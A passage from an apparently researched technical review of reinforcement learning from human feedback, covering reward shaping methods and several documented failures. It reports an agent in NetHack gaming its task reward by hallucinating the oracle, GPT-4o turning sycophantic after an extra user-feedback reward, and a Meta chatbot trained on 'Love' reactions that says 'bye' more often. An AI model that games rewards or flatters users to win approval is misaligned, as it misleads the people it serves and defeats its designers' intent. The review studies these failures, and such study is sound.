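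Sorting participants by their pattern of feedback gave two groups of 17, with 5 people left over. People in one group rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the action-feedback model predicts. The other group rewarded any move that kept the dog on the path, even one away from the house. Neither model predicts this, and a reward-maximising dog could exploit it by pacing up and down. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising learner.

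The researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, and 92 per cent said yes. So most participants believed that later praise would outweigh earlier scolding. They may still have assumed that dogs don't think ahead, because someone could believe a dog would like that outcome and still doubt that it would plan a detour to get it.

Feedback on isolated moves may also differ from feedback in a long training session. In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog was scripted to improve until it walked the path perfectly, then to walk the loop on the last day. The loop now earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. Praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but stayed above zero. Some people were apparently weaning the dog off rewards, which would make the total reward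 for a circuit smaller but still positive.

A far-sighted agent that maximised the feedback from the first experiment would walk round the garden for ever instead of going through the door. The average loop earns 0.2 per step, which is worth about 20 in total with γ = 0.99, while the largest possible reward for stepping through the door is 1. This assumes that trainers would keep rewarding the loop. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) report that when some of the dogs ran standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and backtracked to collect more praise, people went on rewarding the same steps.

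Ho and colleagues explain this with the difference between reward and value. Eating honey is rewarding in itself, whereas opening the jar has value because it leads to honey. Praise for opening the jar makes sense as information that the learner is on the right track. That information remains useful after the teacher leaves. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student's short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work. A learner that only wanted the praise would have no reason to continue.

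Later work supports this account. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports three further sets of experiments in which people showed a strong bias towards communicative feedback. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. An agent that responds only to the harm in a punishment would ignore the harmless version.

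### The same step, praised and scolded

Even if feedback is a comment on an action, it could be a fixed function of state and action, which a designer could learn from examples. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether feedback also depends on the learner's policy. They told online participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing certain cells, and showed them how it behaved. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

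Participants then trained the dog for three episodes, rating every step from −50 to 50. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the detour, so the first step was the same action in the same place for all participants.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

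An approval model that sees only the state and the action can't reproduce this pattern. If it were fitted to equal amounts of data from the three groups, it would predict about −6, which would even have the wrong sign for trainers whose dog had been bad.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does:

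$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

When the plate robot is holding the plate and γ = 0.9, driving to the dishwasher is worth 8.1. If the robot puts the plate down half the time it reaches this point, it can expect 6.8 on average, so driving has an advantage of 1.3. That advantage falls to 0.2 when the robot drives nine times out of ten, and to zero when it always drives. Praise that tracks the advantage therefore fades as the robot learns. The same mediocre action can also earn a poor performer praise and a good performer criticism.

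The advantage only partly matches the data. A dog that always takes the detour is doing what it usually does, so its advantage is zero, yet these dogs got the harshest mean rating. Trainers seem to compare the dog's behaviour with what they want as well as with what it did before. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on the policy, but weaker evidence that the advantage is the right formula.

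Trainers also have to notice how the agent's behaviour is changing. In the second experiment by Ho and colleagues, people's ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its scripted skill at 0.93 on average, but the dog moved on a simple grid where people could see every move. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell if their feedback has improved an agent.

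Rating recordings avoids part of this problem, because there is no live learner to encourage. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight people rate a fixed set of recorded clips. Their ratings were still very uneven, and some people used certain grades for only one clip. The researchers concluded that their fitting method coped with this variation. The study could not show whether the same raters would have judged a learner differently as it improved.

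### Counting the future twice

A reward covers one step, and the learning algorithm adds up the rewards over many steps. A trainer who approves of a move because of where it leads is already counting some of its later consequences. If the algorithm then adds up the trainer's judgements, it counts those consequences again.

Suppose a trainer judges each action of the plate robot by its true value, the task return if the robot takes that action and then loads the plate as quickly as possible. On the direct route the three judgements are 8.1, 9 and 10, all for the same 10 points. Their discounted sum is 8.1 + 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 24.3, three times the real return of 8.1. In general, a reward k steps away is part of the present judgement and of the next k, so the agent counts it k + 1 times. If the task reward is also added, with w = 1, the agent counts that distant reward k + 2 times.

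This overcounting favours delay. The table compares the direct route with two others, and shows what happens if the trainer reports advantages relative to a robot that always takes the direct route.

| Behaviour | Task return | Sum of value judgements | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the plate directly | 8.1 | 24.3 | 0 |
| Put it down once, pick it up, then load | 6.6 | 32.8 | −1.5 |
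| Put it down and pick it up for ever | 0 | 69.1 | −8.1 |

Every value judgement is correct, and at the first step the trainer rates driving at 8.1 and putting the plate down at 6.6. A robot that acts on each judgement as it comes will load the plate, but one that maximises the sum of the judgements never will.

Exact advantages don't have this problem. Each can be written as the task reward for the step, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. When the agent adds them up, the value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is the real return minus the value of the starting state, which is 8.1 here whatever the agent does.

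That cancellation requires the trainer to subtract the right amount at every step and keep the same standard of comparison throughout. The studies of positivity and of the virtual dog suggest that people do neither. If a trainer adds a little over 1.1 to every advantage out of kindness, endlessly putting the plate down and picking it up again has the highest total of the three.

MacGlashan and colleagues avoid the sum altogether. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each piece of feedback f to change the policy directly:

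$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}.$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and α is the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. In a standard actor-critic algorithm, a learned "critic" estimates how much better or worse a step went than expected. In COACH, a person supplies that estimate. If the feedback equals the action value or the advantage under the current policy, the method converges to a local optimum of the task return. A wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds learned five behaviours through COACH.

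TAMER also avoids the sum, because it looks only at immediate approval. But it treats feedback as a fixed property of the action. When a trainer praises a good move less because the robot has mastered it, TAMER lowers its estimate of that move. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case on their robot in which this can lead to unlearning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly classifies TAMER as a replacement for the task reward and COACH as guidance that acts on the policy's update without changing the reward.

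## Can human feedback be added without changing which behaviour is best?

A designer can add human feedback without changing which behaviour is best by giving the feedback a particular mathematical form, shrinking its weight to zero over time, or using it to guide the agent's choices rather than to alter the reward. These methods treat the task reward, R, as the complete goal. This protects the task from a trainer who praises too freely, but a trainer who knows something R leaves out will have little or no lasting influence.

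### Rewards that cancel out

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm tried to train a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains their proof with a simplified bicycle that moves forwards or backwards along a line of positions. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every forward move, going forward and back again earns 1 point instead of losing 2, so the agent does best by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every backward move, the round trip loses 2 points again.

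The general rule assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding F to the task reward leaves the best policies unchanged for any choice of Φ, as long as Φ is zero where an episode ends. To see why, add up the extra rewards along any route that starts in state s₀:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

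Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The last potential is zero if the episode ends, and discounting shrinks it to zero if the episode never ends. The potentials therefore add the same total to every route from s₀.

Klassen's version of the proof starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the best action values in terms of one another: Q*(s, a) is the expected value of R + γ max Q*(s′, a′). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

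$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = E\Big[R + F + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, and its solution is Q* − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action has the highest value. The values of all other policies shift by the same amount, so a policy that is nearly best for R + F is also nearly best for R.

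We can check this with the plate robot from the earlier sections, which can load the plate or drive laps of the kitchen. Let γ be 0.95, and let Φ be 4 at the open dishwasher and 0 once the plate is loaded. Loading now earns 10 − 4 = 6. Each lap earns 0.95 × 4 − 4 = −0.2, so circling forever is worth −4. Both returns have fallen by exactly 4, and loading is still 10 points better. If the designer mistakenly gave the finished state a potential of −12, loading would be worth −5.4, which is less than −4, so the robot would circle.

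Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form is safe in every environment. Suppose that two routes from the same state to the end of the episode collect different totals of F, say 3 and 5. In an environment where these are the only routes and R gives 1 point more for the one with the lower total, that route is better by 1 point under R alone, but the other is better by 1 point under R + F. To be safe everywhere, F must therefore have the same total along every route from a state s to the end. Call this total −Φ(s). A move to s′ followed by any route from there collects F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), which must also equal −Φ(s). Rearranging gives the formula for F.

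Feedback must have the potential form to guarantee that the best policy stays the same in every environment, but other feedback can leave it unchanged in a particular one. For example, equal approval for laps and loading does not have the potential form, yet it leaves the robot's best policy unchanged at a weight of 0.4. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues note in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about how actions lead from one state to another.

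A potential can give the agent a head start. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that, for some simple learning algorithms, a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as starting the agent's value estimates at Φ. The ideal potential is V*(s), the return of the best policy from each state s. Designers rarely know V*, but they can approximate it. For a grid where each move loses the agent 1 point and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

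### A trainer who gives exact advantages

With V* as the potential, the average reward for an action becomes Q*(s, a) − V*(s). This is the optimal advantage, A*, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The previous section described a proposal that people's feedback resembles an advantage measured against the agent's usual behaviour. If a trainer's feedback instead exactly equalled A*, which is measured against the best behaviour, adding it to the task reward at any weight would not change which behaviour is best.

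As the previous section showed, an advantage equals the task reward plus a change in value, so on average

$$R + wA^* = (1+w)R + w\big[\gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)\big].$$

The bracketed term has the potential form, and multiplying R by the positive number 1 + w doesn't change which policy is best. The necessity result still holds, because it concerns an extra reward F that must leave the best policy unchanged for every R, whereas A* is calculated from the R in use.

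For the robot that already holds the plate, with γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the direct route is worth 8.1 both in task reward alone and with feedback added. Adding feedback lowers the value of putting the plate down once from 6.6 to 5.0, and the value of doing so for ever from 0 to −8.1. The order of the three stays the same, and the gaps between them double.

This trainer never praises. The right move gets silence, and a wrong move gets a penalty equal to the return it costs. Real trainers mostly praise, so suppose that this one adds a constant b to every judgement. The direct route takes three steps and is now worth 8.1 + 2.71wb, while putting the plate down and picking it up for ever is worth −8.1w + 10wb. The endless loop is better when

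$$b > 1.11\,\frac{1+w}{w}.$$

With w = 1, the robot never loads the plate if b is above 2.2. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is only about 0.2.

Constant feedback b can fit the potential form only if Φ is −b/(1 − γ) in every state before the end and the feedback for the final step is b/(1 − γ) instead of b. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, the trainer would have to give 10 for loading the plate and 1 for everything else.

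### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

A potential is defined over states, but people tend to comment on actions. In 2010, Knox and Stone tried converting feedback on actions into a potential by setting Φ(s) to the highest approval that the model predicts for any action in state s. But if a trainer gives +1 for the right move and −1 for the wrong one in every state, the highest prediction is 1 everywhere. Without discounting, all differences in potential are then zero, and the agent learns nothing from this feedback about which move was right.

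A 2003 extension by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan assigns potentials to pairs of states and actions. This shifts the agent's values by −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the expert's advice can still get lost. If an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and sets both potentials to 1, moving from one to the other earns no extra reward when there is no discounting.

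Harutyunyan and colleagues let the expert specify any reward function, R†, and had the agent learn a matching potential, Φ, during training. Φ is a second value function that learns to predict the discounted sum of −R†. The agent receives the change in Φ as extra reward, which equals R† on average once Φ has settled. They argued that the best policies would stay the same if Φ started at zero, because the extra rewards add up to minus the starting potential.

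They tested the method on a grid of 400 cells, with the goal in the opposite corner from the start, and gave extra reward for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, an agent that added this reward directly to R got worse with time because it found a loop that earned extra reward. The agent with the learned potential avoided the loop and learned faster than one with no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues repeated the grid test and also found that good advice sped up learning. But they showed, mathematically and in experiments, that the method can change the best policy. If the extra reward equals R† on average, the agent is in effect training on R + R†, the plain sum that caused trouble before. In the kitchen example, suppose R† is 1 for every action and γ is 0.95. For a robot that circles for ever, Φ settles at −20 for a lap and −1 for loading. The extra reward for a lap is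 then 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1, and loading also gets an extra 1 on top of its 10 points. Circling is worth 20 in total and loading is worth 11, so the robot circles.

The invariance argument relies on subtracting the potential's value at the start of learning, which was zero, but the potential has changed by the time the robot chooses between a lap and loading. If the robot adds the current Φ back, a lap is worth 20 − 20 = 0 and loading is worth 11 − 1 = 10, so it loads the plate. However, this also removes everything the advice contributed. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction term that restores the invariance, and found that good advice then no longer sped up learning.

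They proposed a simpler method called policy invariant explicit shaping, which leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's policy towards the advice. The bias is strong at first and gradually falls to zero. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with useful advice and still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

### Letting the weight fade

Fading also works for the plain sum, R + wĤ. As w shrinks, an agent that keeps trying all its actions can unlearn errors it picked up from the feedback. With γ = 0.95, loading the plate becomes better than circling once w falls below 0.53. If w starts at 5 and shrinks by 2 per cent after every attempt, this takes 112 attempts.

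If w shrinks only at the end of an attempt, it stays at 5 for a robot that circles from the start, because that robot never finishes its first attempt. Knox and Stone mention in a footnote that Mountain Car also allows policies that never reach the goal. A designer can avoid this problem by shrinking w after a fixed number of steps or by limiting the length of each attempt.

Some systems work well without fading out the human feedback. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, had people label states and actions in recorded play of two Atari games as good or bad. A neural network learned from these labels, and the agent received an extra reward of 0.2 for taking the action the network rated best and 0.1 for reaching a state it rated good. These weights stayed constant. The agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4 per cent more than a human expert, and matched the expert in Skiing.

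These results are averages over only five runs per game. Early in training, the agent could get stuck in a cycle that earned it predicted approval, so the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever the state barely changed from one step to the next. The penalty worked in these games, but it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and the researchers suggest converting the network's output into a potential as future work. It is also unclear how much the game score contributed in Bowling, since an earlier system that learned from human feedback alone averaged about 180.

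### Guiding the choice of action

In action biasing, the agent learns its action values, Q, from the task reward alone. Predicted approval enters only when the agent chooses what to do:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + w\hat H(s,a)\big].$$

Control sharing is a cruder method in which the approval model picks the action with some probability, and the agent picks its own otherwise. The human influence can fade in both methods, leaving an agent that acts on values learned from R.

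With either method, a trainer who approves equally of every action does not change which action is best. For the plate robot with γ = 0.95, loading has a value of 10, and driving one lap before loading has a value of 9.5. Equal approval adds the same amount to both, so the robot loads whatever weight the feedback is given. The trainer can also approve more in some states than in others without changing the robot's choice, because only differences between actions in the same state matter.

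A wrong preference still causes bad behaviour while the bias lasts. If the trainer prefers laps by 0.6 and w is 1, a lap scores higher than loading. The robot faces the same choice after each lap, so it keeps circling until w falls below about 0.83.

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats each press as evidence about whether an action is right. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, assumed that a teacher judges each action correctly with probability C, which they set to 0.7. Let Δ be the number of positive presses for an action minus the number of negative ones. The probability that the action is good is then

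$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

One approval makes this 0.70 and two make it 0.84, while one disapproval makes it 0.30. An action with no feedback stays at 0.5. The agent multiplies this number by the probability that it would have chosen the action from Q alone, which is proportional to e^{Q(s,a)/τ}, where the temperature τ sets how random its choices are. The agent then rescales the products to add up to 1.

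Multiplying by P_c(a) is the same as adding τ ln P_c(a) to Q, so policy shaping is also a form of action biasing. In Cederborg and colleagues' experiments, τ was 1.5, so one approval for an action and one disapproval for its rival shifted the difference between them by about 1.3 points. In their version of Pac-Man, each food pellet was worth 10 points and winning was worth 500. Repeated feedback has a larger effect. Approval can at most double an action's odds against one with no feedback, but enough disapproval can bring its probability close to zero.

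Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded moves, and compared their judgments with those of a program that followed a single winning strategy. They also varied what they told the volunteers about silence. The scores below are averages over 1,000 games of learning.

| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program with one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
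| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence counts as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence counts as disapproval | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the program to be the better teacher. But it had marked some moves as bad only because they belonged to a different winning strategy, whereas people might approve of several winning strategies. Q-learning always found a best policy on these boards eventually, so the scores measure how much the feedback helped during learning.

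### Eight methods on Mountain Car

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight combinations, including the plain sum, a potential, action biasing and control sharing. They used two approval models from a pool of 19 trainers, the best performer and one near the middle of the group. The agent learned with SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates Q from the actions the agent takes. Each result averages at least 30 runs of 500 episodes, using the best setting found for that method.

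| Use of the approval model | Reward over the whole run |
|---|---|
| Add wĤ to R, with w fading | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Use Ĥ as an extra input to Q | Worse than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Start Q at a multiple of Ĥ | Small, inconsistent gain |
| Add a constant multiple of Ĥ to Q, for choosing and for learning | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Offer "do what Ĥ prefers" as an extra action | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
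| Add wĤ to Q for choosing only, with w fading (action biasing) | Best with both models |
| Let Ĥ choose with a fading probability (control sharing) | Second best |
| Turn Ĥ into a potential | Least influence overall |

These rankings come mainly from agents whose value estimates started at about −120. Starting them at 0 works well for SARSA(λ) on its own, but it interferes with guidance. The agent loses 1 point at every step, so an estimate of 0 is too high and falls when the agent tries an action. If the approval model steers the agent towards a good action, that action's estimate drops, and the bad actions it hasn't tried look better. When estimates started at 0, the plain sum was the only method that consistently improved final performance.

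Action biasing and control sharing were also the only methods that earned more reward over the whole run than an agent that followed the best trainer's model. Knox and Stone then ran SARSA(λ) without feedback for twice as many episodes, and it still did worse than almost all the successful combinations. A method can leave the best policy unchanged and still affect which policy the agent reaches, because a learning algorithm may settle on a worse one.

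Knox and Stone suspect that the potential had little influence because human feedback mostly compares actions within a state and contains little information about which states are better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which did not use such information.

### A second task and live feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) compared the four most successful methods again, on Mountain Car and a new task, cart pole. In cart pole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the approval model for cart pole.

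Action biasing and control sharing beat both SARSA(λ) and the approval model on both tasks, over the whole run and at its end. Adding Ĥ to Q for both choosing actions and learning did the same on cart pole, but by a smaller margin. The plain sum made no significant difference on cart pole, even at the best weight tested. The researchers also compared the methods across a range of weights by their worst result, how many weights helped and whether the same weights worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing, which only guide the choice of action, again did best.

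Positive loops probably don't explain why the plain sum did poorly on cart pole. The agent is supposed to keep the episode going, so a constant bonus per step rewards the right behaviour. Knox and Stone argue that extra reward guides exploration only indirectly, by distorting the values the agent is trying to learn, whereas action biasing changes which actions the agent tries and lets it learn accurate values from the results.

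They also let a person give feedback while the agent was learning from R. A weight that simply fades is unsuitable here, because the trainer may step in late or correct only one part of the task. So the researchers kept a number between 0 and 1 for each feature of the situation, such as being near a particular position and speed. It rises when the trainer is active in that situation and decays otherwise. The weight for the current situation is

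$$w = c\,\frac{\sum_i e_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i},$$

where eᵢ records recent training for feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature applies now, and c is the maximum weight. For action biasing in Mountain Car, c was 100. If the current situation closely matches one the trainer has just worked on, the fraction might be 0.9 and the weight 90. In an unfamiliar part of the valley the fraction might be 0.05, which gives a weight of 5.

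One of the researchers acted as trainer, starting either at the first episode or later, after 20 episodes in Mountain Car and 25 in cart pole. Agents with action biasing or control sharing did better than SARSA(λ) in every condition. With only three runs per condition, though, the differences were not statistically significant.

These experiments support guiding choices over adding rewards when R is complete, but only for one learning algorithm and two small tasks. The comparisons without live feedback used approval models from only three training sessions. Knox and Stone mention a 2011 study by Sridharan in which action biasing also improved learning on a third task, a ball-keeping game, with a larger weight when the two policies agreed. Xiao and colleagues showed that a plain sum can succeed in Atari games, which have much larger state spaces, but they did not compare it with action biasing,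 so it is unclear which would do better there.

### When the trainer knows more than the task reward

Mountain Car and cart pole can't show what happens when R leaves something out, because a program's score decides which agent did best. In the earlier example, a child is near the robot's direct route. That route is worth 8.1 and the detour is worth 6.6, so neither a potential nor a fading weight can keep the robot on the detour.

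Policy shaping can have a more lasting effect, because the agent doesn't discard old feedback. With the settings from the Pac-Man experiment, the robot would take the direct route 74 per cent of the time without feedback. One scolding would reduce this to 63 per cent, and five to about 7 per cent. But lasting feedback can also preserve a trainer's mistakes, particularly when two actions have similar values. The method is no longer guaranteed to end with the best policy for R.

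Another drawback of permanently biasing the choice of action is that the robot doesn't learn to plan around the disapproval. Suppose the person objects only to the step right beside the child. If the disapproval is part of the reward, the robot can learn to turn off several steps earlier, where the detour is shorter. With action biasing, the values it learns from R don't reflect the danger, so it may drive right up to the child before the bias changes its course.

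No method can guarantee the best policy for R and also let the trainer permanently correct R. If the designer learns of the danger from the trainer's presses, the designer can add a penalty for it to the task reward. A penalty of 2 points for the first step past the child lowers the direct route's value to 6.1, below the detour's 6.6. The designer can then use potential-based shaping or fading guidance to speed up learning without undoing the correction.

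## Can reward signals that look harmless alone cause harm together?

Two reward signals that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour when added together. One signal may teach the agent the skills it needs to exploit a flaw in the other. Or several signals may each slightly encourage a bad habit, but only cause it when combined. The clearest experimental case comes from the computer game NetHack. Since 2025, companies that train commercial language models have also reported unintended effects from rewards they had added.

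### A reward learned from game messages

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon level by level, fighting monsters and collecting useful objects. One standard task for AI agents is to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The task reward, R, is 0 until the agent stands near the oracle, when it becomes 50, so an agent that starts with no skill has nothing to learn from.

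Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward to guide the agent. It came from Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which took the place of the human judge. They built the reward in three steps:

1. They collected game messages, such as "The door opens", from recordings of agents at different stages of training. NetHack shows a message on about 10 to 20 per cent of its screens.
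2. They gave Llama 2 500,000 pairs of messages and asked which one was the better sign of progress, or whether neither was. The prompt told it to prefer play that raised the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.
3. They fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, counting "neither" as half a vote for each message.

They then rescaled the model's scores and set every score below the median to zero. On the oracle task, the agent's reward for a screen showing message m was

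$$10R + 0.1\,\frac{\hat H(m)}{N(m)^3},$$

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The division guards against the loops described in earlier sections. A message earns its full score once, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time, so repeating it for ever earns only about 20 per cent more than seeing it once. When the researchers removed the division in a test on the game score, the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing objects that its actions did not let it use.

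The learned reward was small compared with the task reward. Finding the oracle was worth 500 points, while a new message with a score of 1 was worth 0.1. Whatever went wrong, the designers had not weighted approval above the goal.

### What each reward did alone

An agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The preference-trained agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, whereas the score-trained agent rushed down to levels where it was too weak to survive. The score-trained agent also killed its own pet 99.4 per cent of the time, partly because this earned points. The preference-trained agent did so 33.4 per cent of the time, though this varied widely between runs.

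Many of the highest-scoring messages were about opening doors or finding hidden passages. Llama 2 favoured events that tend to lead to something good, much as Sophie's human trainers praised an empty bowl that the robot was about to need. This gave the agent frequent hints about how to make progress. The preferences themselves mattered, because an agent that received the same reward for every message did much worse.

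In *Motif*, its summary of the work, the Montreal research institute Mila reports that an agent trained only on the task reward never found the oracle, and neither did one trained only on the learned reward. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. No earlier method had made real progress on the oracle task without human demonstrations.

### How the agent reached the oracle

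Klissarov and colleagues watched the successful agent and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appeared, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. The agent killed the mold and ate its corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as creatures from other parts of the game. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The program that gives the task reward checks only whether a nearby character looks like the oracle, so it counted the task as complete.

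The task reward contained the loophole and gave the agent 50 points for using it. The learned reward trained the agent to fight and stay alive. Without those skills, it could not have waited for a yellow mold or survived the encounter that followed. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", in which rewards lead to aligned behaviour when an agent optimises them separately but to misaligned behaviour when it optimises them together.

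The name may overstate how much of the problem comes from adding the rewards together. R rewarded a hallucinated oracle from the start, so hallucinating may well be among the best policies for R alone. The agent trained on R looked harmless only because it never earned a first reward to learn from. On this reading, the learned reward made the agent competent enough to respond to a bad incentive already in R, and a stronger agent might have learned to hallucinate without it.

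In the first of two experiments that help to settle this, the researchers left the learned reward alone and changed R so that success counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. The agent trained on both rewards still found the oracle, though less often. So the learned reward had taught it skills useful for the real task, and closing the loophole in R removed the incentive to misuse them.

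In the second, they left R alone and reworded the prompt for Llama 2. They now asked it to summarise each "message" instead of analysing each "description", to comment on its uncertainty, and to pick the message more likely to show improvement. The agent trained with the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle, even though R would still have rewarded it for finding a hallucinated one. The flaw in R was therefore necessary for the bad behaviour but not sufficient, because whether training led the agent to that behaviour depended on the details of the learned reward.

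A designer could hardly have predicted this from reading the two prompts. Performance on the game score did not differ significantly between them, so a test on that task would have suggested that they were interchangeable. The researchers tried only one rewording, so it is unclear how many other reasonable prompts would lead to hallucination. A better language model would not necessarily have been safer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led to success on the oracle task much more consistently than two smaller versions, but with the original prompt, the agent succeeded mostly by hallucinating.

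Potential-based shaping or a fading weight would not have fixed the problem, because both preserve the best policies for R, including any that rely on hallucination.

### Small pushes that add up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's system prompt in response, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

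OpenAI first explained briefly, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, in the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

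OpenAI was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may together have tipped the model toward sycophancy. It believed they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The company did not report the reward weights or any results for a model trained without one of the changes. Memory and fresher data are not reward terms, so even if the assessment is right, the sycophancy came from more than a combination of rewards.

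Some invented numbers show why the suggested mechanism is plausible. Suppose that the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and that two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. With either new signal added, the candid answer still leads by 0.4. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Under the KL penalty formula from the first section, with β at 0.1, training with either signal alone divides the odds of the flattering answer by about 55, while training with both multiplies them by about 7. The primary reward's scores are the same in every case, and a developer who tested each new signal separately would approve both.

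OpenAI ran several kinds of test before the release:

- **Offline evaluations**, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations** mostly looked for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model.
- **A/B tests**, which give different versions to different users, suggested that people liked the update. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to get.
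- **Expert testers** did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some said that the model felt slightly off.

The company released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called the release the wrong decision. The testers' vague unease was more informative than the measurements.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta ran a similar experiment and published the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot using a model that predicted which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that Meta AI users can attach to a message. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained this model of approval on a million replies, a tenth of which had received hearts.

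They combined this model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both fitted to comparisons by expert annotators. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight on Love. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
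|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
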